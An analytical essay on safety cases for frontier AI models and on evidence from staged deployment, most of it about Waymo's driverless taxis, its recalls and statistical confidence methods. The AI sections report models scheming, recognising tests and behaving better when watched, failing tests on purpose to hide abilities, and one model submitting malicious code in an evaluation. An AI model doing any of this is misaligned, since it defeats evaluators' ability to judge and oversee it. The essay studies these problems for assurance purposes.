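A frontier model (one at least as capable as today's most advanced models) usually has no suitable reference model, so its developer needs a more direct argument for its safety. Since 2024, researchers have proposed putting that argument in a safety case. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four types of argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Evidence from earlier models supports some of these types much more than others.

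| Argument | Central claim | What earlier models can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model couldn't cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Strong evidence, if a more capable model lacked the ability |
| Control | Monitoring and restrictions would stop it | Tests of the same restrictions on a more capable model |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | Little, because training can change its tendencies |
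| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the model safe | The advisers' record of judging earlier models |

Inability arguments depend most on earlier models. They begin with a red team, a group that plays the attacker and lists ways the model could help cause a catastrophe. The team then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those plans. Developers fine-tune the model to do the tasks, and if it still fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability. Clymer and colleagues add that developers must show that fine-tuning would have brought out the ability, that the model will stay incapable while in use, and that the red team was inventive enough to compete with real attackers.

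If an earlier model fails all 50 proxy tasks, the 3/p rule gives an upper limit of 6% on its success rate on such tasks, at 95% confidence. The same limit should hold for a weaker model with similar training. It doesn't carry over to a stronger model, whose developer can use the old result only as a starting point for a forecast.

Control arguments work similarly because they assume the model is trying to do harm. If monitoring stopped a more capable model that the developers had told to evade it, the same monitoring should stop a less capable one, whatever that model's intentions. A deference argument relies on advisers with a good record of judging earlier models, but a newer model may fail in ways they have never seen.

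*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an inability case whose objective is to show that the chance of the model causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in ten million per year. By the 3/p rule, showing this from experience alone would take 30 million years without such an event, so nearly all the support has to come from the argument that the model lacks dangerous abilities.

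The sketch also specifies when the evidence expires. It allows for a year of improvements in prompting and in the software around the model, and for further training that uses up to about a tenth of the original training computation. Once the model exceeds these limits, the developer must write a new case. The limits are a reasonable way to restrict growth in ability, but computation is a poor guide to changes in behaviour, as the brief fine-tuning of GPT-4o on insecure code showed.

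### How developers use earlier models

Some developers already justify releasing a model by comparing it with an earlier one. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify. Before the release, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The fine-tuned model was still less capable than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both fields. This is a strong form of the argument because the new model was tested under harsher conditions, with its safeguards removed. The argument still depends on OpenAI having set the threshold correctly and assessed o3 accurately.

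Anthropic made a similar comparison in its system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.1, also in August 2025. Its policy required a full assessment only if a model was "notably more capable" than its predecessor or had accumulated six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Opus 4.1 met neither condition, so Anthropic relied on its assessment of Opus 4, though it voluntarily repeated some tests. Unlike Appendix 2, this policy allowed an earlier assessment to cover a somewhat more capable model.

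Company policies also refer to safety cases, including the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI explained in July 2026 how its practices fit the EU code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*) and introduced safety cases that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now requires a review before its own staff can use a model outside research, and another before public release. The separate review for internal use matters when evidence comes from an earlier model, because a model that helps run a company's systems has opportunities for harm that a public chatbot lacks.

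### A critique from safety engineers

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that the safety cases described by both Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues use the name of an established method but leave out much of its substance. They mainly object that such cases concentrate on the decision to deploy. In aerospace, they argue, an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in testing. A developer who only tests the finished model leaves out most of the evidence that a traditional safety case would contain.

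Feakins and colleagues also find the hazard analysis too narrow. Clymer and colleagues count an outcome as a catastrophe if it causes, for example, thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes hazardous only when the damage reaches that level, and who decides. A safety case limited to catastrophes can also leave out lesser harms, such as those from sycophancy. In their own example, Feakins and colleagues begin with two hazardous events, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction, and gather evidence on each from development, deployment and the period after release.

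This critique is especially important when a developer relies on an earlier model. A good test result shows that the earlier model behaved well but not why. If the developer recorded which data it removed and which training signal discouraged bad behaviour, a reviewer can check whether the successor's training used the same measures. Without those records, the reviewer can't tell whether the two models share the causes of the good result. But Feakins and colleagues offer only an illustrative case based on published research, so they haven't shown that a fuller safety case would reveal more about a real frontier model.

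Clymer and colleagues suggest that outside experts write a "risk case" against each model, for evaluators to read alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. This objection is less convincing, because an opposing case from outsiders is a different proposal, and it directly addresses the confirmation bias that Leveson and Haddon-Cave described.

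### Models that recognise tests

Using any of this evidence means assuming that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Unlike a braking system, a language model may notice that it is being tested and behave more carefully. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models about 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a random test as more test-like than a random real example 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored 92%.

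Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which extra training reduced a model's rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But models behaved better when they thought they were being tested, so OpenAI and Apollo Research couldn't rule out that this recognition caused part of the improvement.

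Comparisons between an old model and a new one are particularly likely to mislead when the two recognise tests at different rates. Suppose both misbehave 2% of the time in real use and in tests they don't recognise, but only 0.1% of the time in tests they do recognise. If the old model recognises 20% of tests, it will misbehave in 1.62% of all tests. If the new one recognises 80%, it will misbehave in 0.48%. The new model will look more than three times as safe, although the two are equally dangerous in real use.

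In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. Their lower attack rate may partly reflect this awareness, so it can't show on its own how much safer they are. Evaluators can reduce this problem by making tests more realistic and by comparing how often each model recognises them, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.

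A model could also hide an ability by failing a test on purpose. The EU chapter requires evaluators to minimise this risk, and developers can make deliberate failure harder by fine-tuning the model on correct solutions to the task. If the model still fails after this training, Clymer and colleagues consider that strong evidence that it lacks the ability, at least for the approaches the training examples cover. Developers have no equally direct check on good behaviour, because training a model to behave well in a test may also teach it to recognise the test.

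## Gaining evidence through limited deployment

A model that recognises tests is one reason good test results may not hold once a system is in use. A more ordinary reason is that no test covers every situation a system will encounter. The sixth premise requires enough direct evidence from the target system to reveal unknown differences, some of which appear only in use. Developers therefore often release a system on a small scale and expand if nothing goes wrong. Makers of automated vehicles rely heavily on this approach.

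### From simulation to a limited service

Developers of automated vehicles typically collect five kinds of evidence before a wide release. Each kind is more realistic than the one before, but a failure while collecting it usually does more harm.

| Stage | What engineers can learn | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | How the software handles rare and dangerous situations, in large numbers | Whether real sensors and people behave like simulated ones |
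| Closed track | How the real vehicle handles staged hazards | How it handles the variety of real traffic |
| Running silently beside a human driver | Where the software's choices differ from the driver's | How other people would react to those choices |
| Supervised driving | How traffic reacts to the vehicle | What would have happened without the supervisor |
| Limited service | How the vehicle performs alone in the permitted area | How it would perform anywhere else |

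When the software runs silently, it receives the sensor data and calculates what it would do, but a person drives. If the driver brakes for a cyclist and the software would not have, engineers have found a possible fault without endangering anyone. Supervised driving, in which the software drives and a person watches, is riskier because it depends on the supervisor's attention. In March 2018, the safety driver of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, had been looking at a phone before the car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road.

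*Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) describes exhaustive testing on real roads as costly, impractical and dangerous, so simulation comes first. Its value depends on how well simulated results predict real ones. Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked this with a real automated car in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). They simulated variations of a scenario and repeated a selection of them on a test track. Of the repeated runs, 62.5% of those that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of those that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track.

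This result is good enough for choosing which tests to run on a track. It is much too weak to support a claim that failures are rare, because about one in fifteen of the runs that looked safe in simulation turned out to be unsafe. Even if the simulator were wrong about only one in 1,000 such runs, a million clean simulated runs could not show that the real failure rate was below one in 1,000. By the 3/p rule, the developer would also need about 3,000 track runs, all agreeing with the simulator, to show that it was that accurate.

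Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software in place of one of the drivers. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software would avoid many crashes caused by human error, but they can't reveal crashes that only the software would cause, because every simulation was based on a crash between human drivers.

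A developer who relies on a simulator therefore needs a separate argument for its credibility. UN guidelines on validating automated driving list five things to assess: what the simulator can represent, how accurately it reproduces physical measurements, whether its code and data are sound, whether its users are competent, and whether it suits the claim being made. The physical measurements should include some that nobody used to tune the simulator. They should also come from situations close to the limit of safe behaviour, because a simulator that accurately predicts easy stops on dry roads may still be wrong about a wet road where the car only just stops in time.

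### Bootstrapping confidence

No feasible amount of testing will show that a vehicle is safe enough for billions of miles, but a developer about to run a small pilot deployment doesn't need to show that yet. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) applies this reasoning to aircraft. Flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made over 62 million. A thousand flights can't support a claim about 62 million, but they may support one about the first six months with a few aircraft. If those months pass safely, they help support a claim about the next six, when more aircraft will be flying.

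A simple formula shows how this works. Suppose an assessor initially considers every probability of failure on demand (pfd) between 0 and 1 equally likely, and the system then completes n runs without failure. The chance that it will complete m more is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 1,000 failure-free runs, the chance that the next 100 will also be failure-free is 1,001/1,101, or 0.91. If they are, the system has the same chance of completing about 110 more without failure. Each step is a tenth longer than the last, so the total number of runs doubles after about seven steps. An assessor who wants 99% confidence can start with a step of only 10 runs.

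This formula depends on a flat prior, which assessors can rarely justify. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) instead uses conservative Bayesian inference, extending a method that Strigini and Povyakalo published in 2013. Before operation begins, the assessor states only the probability that the vehicle has no design fault that could cause a mishap. The method then uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with that probability.

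Suppose this probability is 90%, the vehicle has completed 1,000 trips without a mishap, and the assessor wants to know the chance of 5,000 more. The most pessimistic prior puts the other 10% at a pfd of about 0.00036. A vehicle that faulty would have about a 70% chance of completing the first 1,000 trips, but only about a 12% chance of completing all 6,000. The chance of 5,000 more safe trips is therefore at least

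(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.12) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.70) = 0.94.

The table, from Bishop and colleagues, gives the prior probability of a fault-free vehicle that an assessor needs for different steps.

| Next step, compared with past operation | For 90% confidence | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 times as long | 1% | 7% | 53% |
| 0.2 times as long | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| Equally long | 67% | 82% | 96% |
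| 5 times as long | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as long | 89% | 95% | 99% |

For a short step, an assessor can start with fairly modest beliefs. In the last row, past operation adds almost nothing to the prior belief.

A growing fleet uses up its permitted distance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, the total distance grows with the square of time. Driving five times the past distance brings the total to six times its present value, which the fleet reaches when it is √6, or about 2.45, times its present age. After one year of operation, the permitted distance therefore lasts about another 1.45 years, instead of the five it would last if the fleet stayed the same size. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, the manufacturer quadruples production after five years, and the time the permitted distance will last drops at once from 7.2 years to 4.5. A regulator could use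 such calculations to limit how fast a fleet may grow.

The method suits a self-driving truck in a mine much better than a car for sale to the public. The truck does one job in a controlled place, its software rarely changes, and its safety monitor may be simple enough for engineers to believe it has no faults. Nobody can reasonably believe that of a car in city traffic, so Bishop and colleagues start instead from a belief that the car's accident rate is very low, which has nearly the same effect over a short distance. If an assessor is 80% confident that the rate is no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres, and accepts 90% confidence for each step, each step can be three times as long as all past operation. One test car in the first month could become three in the second and nine in the third, and those nine could then run for another 4.3 months. Treating a very low accident rate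 as if it were zero works for about a million kilometres.

The calculation also assumes that the vehicle and its use stay the same, so a safe record in summer doesn't justify driving in winter. A single mishap removes all the confidence that came from the chance that the vehicle is fault-free. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, when even one serious accident would be a strong warning. It is not reasonable once a large fleet is on the road, because even very safe cars will eventually have accidents. Bishop and colleagues had no method for the period in between.

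### The public's share of the risk

The main ethical objection to limited deployment is that it exposes some people to early risk without their agreement. Pedestrians who cross in front of a driverless taxi, unlike its passengers, have not chosen to be involved. The company gets most of the early benefit, including the evidence the deployment produces.

One reply is that a pilot limits the harm. Suppose a vehicle kills one person every 10 million miles on average, ten times the rate of the average human driver. A pilot of one million miles would have about a 10% chance of causing a death, while a full fleet driving three billion miles in a year would kill about 300 people. Starting small gives developers time to stop before there are many deaths, although it doesn't make a first death less likely if they would eventually drive the same distance anyway.

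Another reply is that human drivers go on killing people while deployment is delayed. Waymo cites a model by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which releasing vehicles slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. But the model assumes that the vehicles are already safer, which is what a pilot is supposed to find out. It also adds up harm across everyone, so it doesn't answer the objection of a group whose own risk has risen. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that in late 2025, after Waymo's taxis had repeatedly passed stopped school buses, the school district in Austin, Texas, asked the company to stay away from schools at the start and end of the day. Such a restriction would have prevented some journeys but removed most of the risk to the children.

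The objection therefore supports placing conditions on pilots, not banning them. Developers should gather all the evidence they can from safer sources first, keep the pilot no larger than its purpose requires, and let someone outside the company decide whether to expand it.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had been in three crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. By standard statistical methods, three crashes are compatible with a long-run average of up to about eight over that distance, which is still less than a seventh of the human figure. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had.

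Waymo compares its crashes with police records from the same counties, adjusted for the parts of each city where its vehicles drive most. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault. People don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the figure for human drivers to account for them. The estimated reduction in injury crashes is 82% with this correction and about 74% without it, so Waymo's vehicles have fewer injury crashes than human drivers either way. In a separate count, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles, and also concludes that the vehicles crash less often than people.

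The record is much weaker on deaths. At the human rate of about one fatality per 100 million miles, we would expect only two or three over this distance, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough for a comparison. The figures also exclude freeways. Analysts also caution that the vehicles drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Developers also want to carry such a record to new cities, and Waymo's own figures show how far that works.

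| City | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

In every city the vehicles did far better than human drivers, which is good evidence that much of their skill carries over from one city to another. The exact crash rate doesn't carry over, since a prediction of injury crashes in Los Angeles based on the Phoenix rate would have been about a third too low. The table covers only five of the 15 cities where Waymo now operates (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*), and none of the five gets much snow.

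Evidence from earlier operation also can't replace all testing in new conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a vehicle that moves to conditions expected to be slightly milder. After 200 failure-free scenarios there, the assessor can be 84% confident that the vehicle meets its target. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this confidence only to about 90%. It then levels off because more old evidence can't remove the doubt about whether the new conditions really are milder.

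The 271.3 million miles also combine several generations of hardware and many software releases. Splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse, as Waymo explains, but the average may not describe the release now on the road. Suppose a release drives 20 million miles without a serious-injury crash before the next one replaces it. That would support a rate below 0.15 per million miles at 95% confidence. That limit is below the human rate of 0.21 but more than ten times the pooled rate of 0.01. Waymo tests each release against its own criteria and keeps a safety case. It uses the pooled crash record to check later whether that process works, not to approve releases.

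### Faults that appeared in service

Such a process can miss dangerous behaviour, as Waymo's recalls show. In August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users will do. The vehicles already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a vehicle waiting behind a stopped school bus as blocking it, and the vehicle drove on while children might be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, states that the behaviour appeared only with this release. Miles driven by earlier releases therefore provided no evidence about it.

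Waymo identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 vehicles by 17 November. Austin's school district still counted five more incidents that month. The Robot Report describes one of the district's 19 incidents, in which a vehicle passed a bus while a student was still in the road. The federal accident investigator, the NTSB, is examining other incidents from January 2026. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the fix. A larger fleet and closer attention could explain part of that increase, but not why incidents continued at all.

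None of these events caused a collision, so none affected the crash statistics. A developer who waits for crashes will find such a fault only when it hurts somebody. Safety researchers therefore distinguish lagging indicators, such as injuries, from leading indicators, such as near misses and traffic violations. Leading indicators are more common, so they give earlier warning, but nobody knows exactly how many illegal passes there are for each injured child.

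Another recall concerned a much older defect. In April 2026 an empty Waymo vehicle on a 40 mph road detected deep floodwater, slowed down and drove in anyway. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect affected both the fifth and sixth generations of the system, going back to March 2022. In this case both generations had the defect because they shared its cause. Four years of driving had not led to a recall, probably because vehicles rarely encounter floodwater on fast roads.

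The most serious problems occurred on freeways. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Waymo vehicles entered closed construction zones near Phoenix once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, and that seven vehicles did so near San Francisco on 18 May. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software sometimes failed to recognise the zone and sometimes gave priority to avoiding other hazards. In the second case, as with the school buses, the software put a sensible aim ahead of a more important one, which separate tests of each behaviour could easily miss. The clusters also show why miles driven by one fleet are not independent, since the seven vehicles near San Francisco had the same software and made the same mistake at the same cones.

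Waymo stopped its freeway service, began installing a fix on 16 June and resumed service on 25 June, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. Nine days of driving could not have shown that the fix worked. If vehicles had been entering freeway construction zones about once a month, Waymo would have needed 30 months without an incident to show from road experience alone that the rate had fallen to one in ten months. The evidence had to come from simulated and staged construction zones, and it was evidently not good enough, because in the autumn three vehicles drove into another closure, on Highway 101 near Burlingame. California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the company then left freeways in every other market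 too. At the end of the month it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

### What the rules require

Under UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, developers must produce a safety case but don't have to meet a set accident rate. Bishop and colleagues explain that developers must keep the safety case up to date with what they learn in operation. A school-bus incident would count as a defeater for a particular claim, and the developer would have to address it.

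UN rules apply in countries that approve vehicles before sale. Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on motorways. Another UN regulation, drafted for automated driving in general, combines a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and reports from vehicles in service.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a stricter standard than Waymo's comparison with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. The government can suspend or withdraw an authorisation after vehicles have entered service.

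In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards. NHTSA acts mainly after that, through mandatory crash reports, investigations and recalls. States decide who may operate the vehicles. California's rules follow the order of evidence described above, with separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial service. The freeway ban changed Waymo's permit but did not end its service on other roads.

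### Stopping or reversing a deployment

A pilot deployment protects the public only if somebody will stop it when the evidence suggests the system is unsafe. Before the pilot starts, the developer and regulator should agree on what results would make them stop it, because a company that has just launched a service has strong reasons to explain away its first accident.

Suppose a developer claims in its safety case that its vehicle will have at most one serious accident per 10 million miles, and the pilot covers one million. A vehicle that just meets the claim has about a 10% chance of at least one serious accident during the pilot and a 0.5% chance of two or more. For a vehicle 20 times worse, the chances are 86% and 59%. Stopping the pilot after two accidents would therefore almost never halt an adequate vehicle, but it would miss about two in five vehicles that are 20 times worse than claimed.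 Stopping after one accident is better if the pause is short and is used to investigate the cause.

Some events should stop the service even if they happen only once. If a vehicle does something that the safety case ruled out, such as driving past a bus while a child is in the road, the safety case is wrong, no matter how many safe miles came before. A fault that every vehicle shares also needs a faster response than a worn part in one vehicle.

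A developer can stop part of a deployment without withdrawing the whole system. On the day of the flood incident, Waymo barred its vehicles from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding, and worked on a permanent fix afterwards. If a new release introduced the fault, the developer may be able to return to the previous one, whose record still applies. This works only if the developer has kept that version usable and hasn't changed the hardware or maps it needs. Waymo can make such changes quickly because it owns all its vehicles. A manufacturer that has sold a million cars has less control over them, and a company that has let people download its AI model can't withdraw the copies.

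Restarting a deployment should also have conditions. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems. The June fix also seemed to correct them, so this time Waymo should have to explain what caused the autumn incidents and why its tests missed that cause. It should also have to show how the new software performs in construction zones that its engineers did not use to develop it. Waymo could then return to a few stretches of freeway without roadworks, then to the other stretches without them, and finally to those with them.
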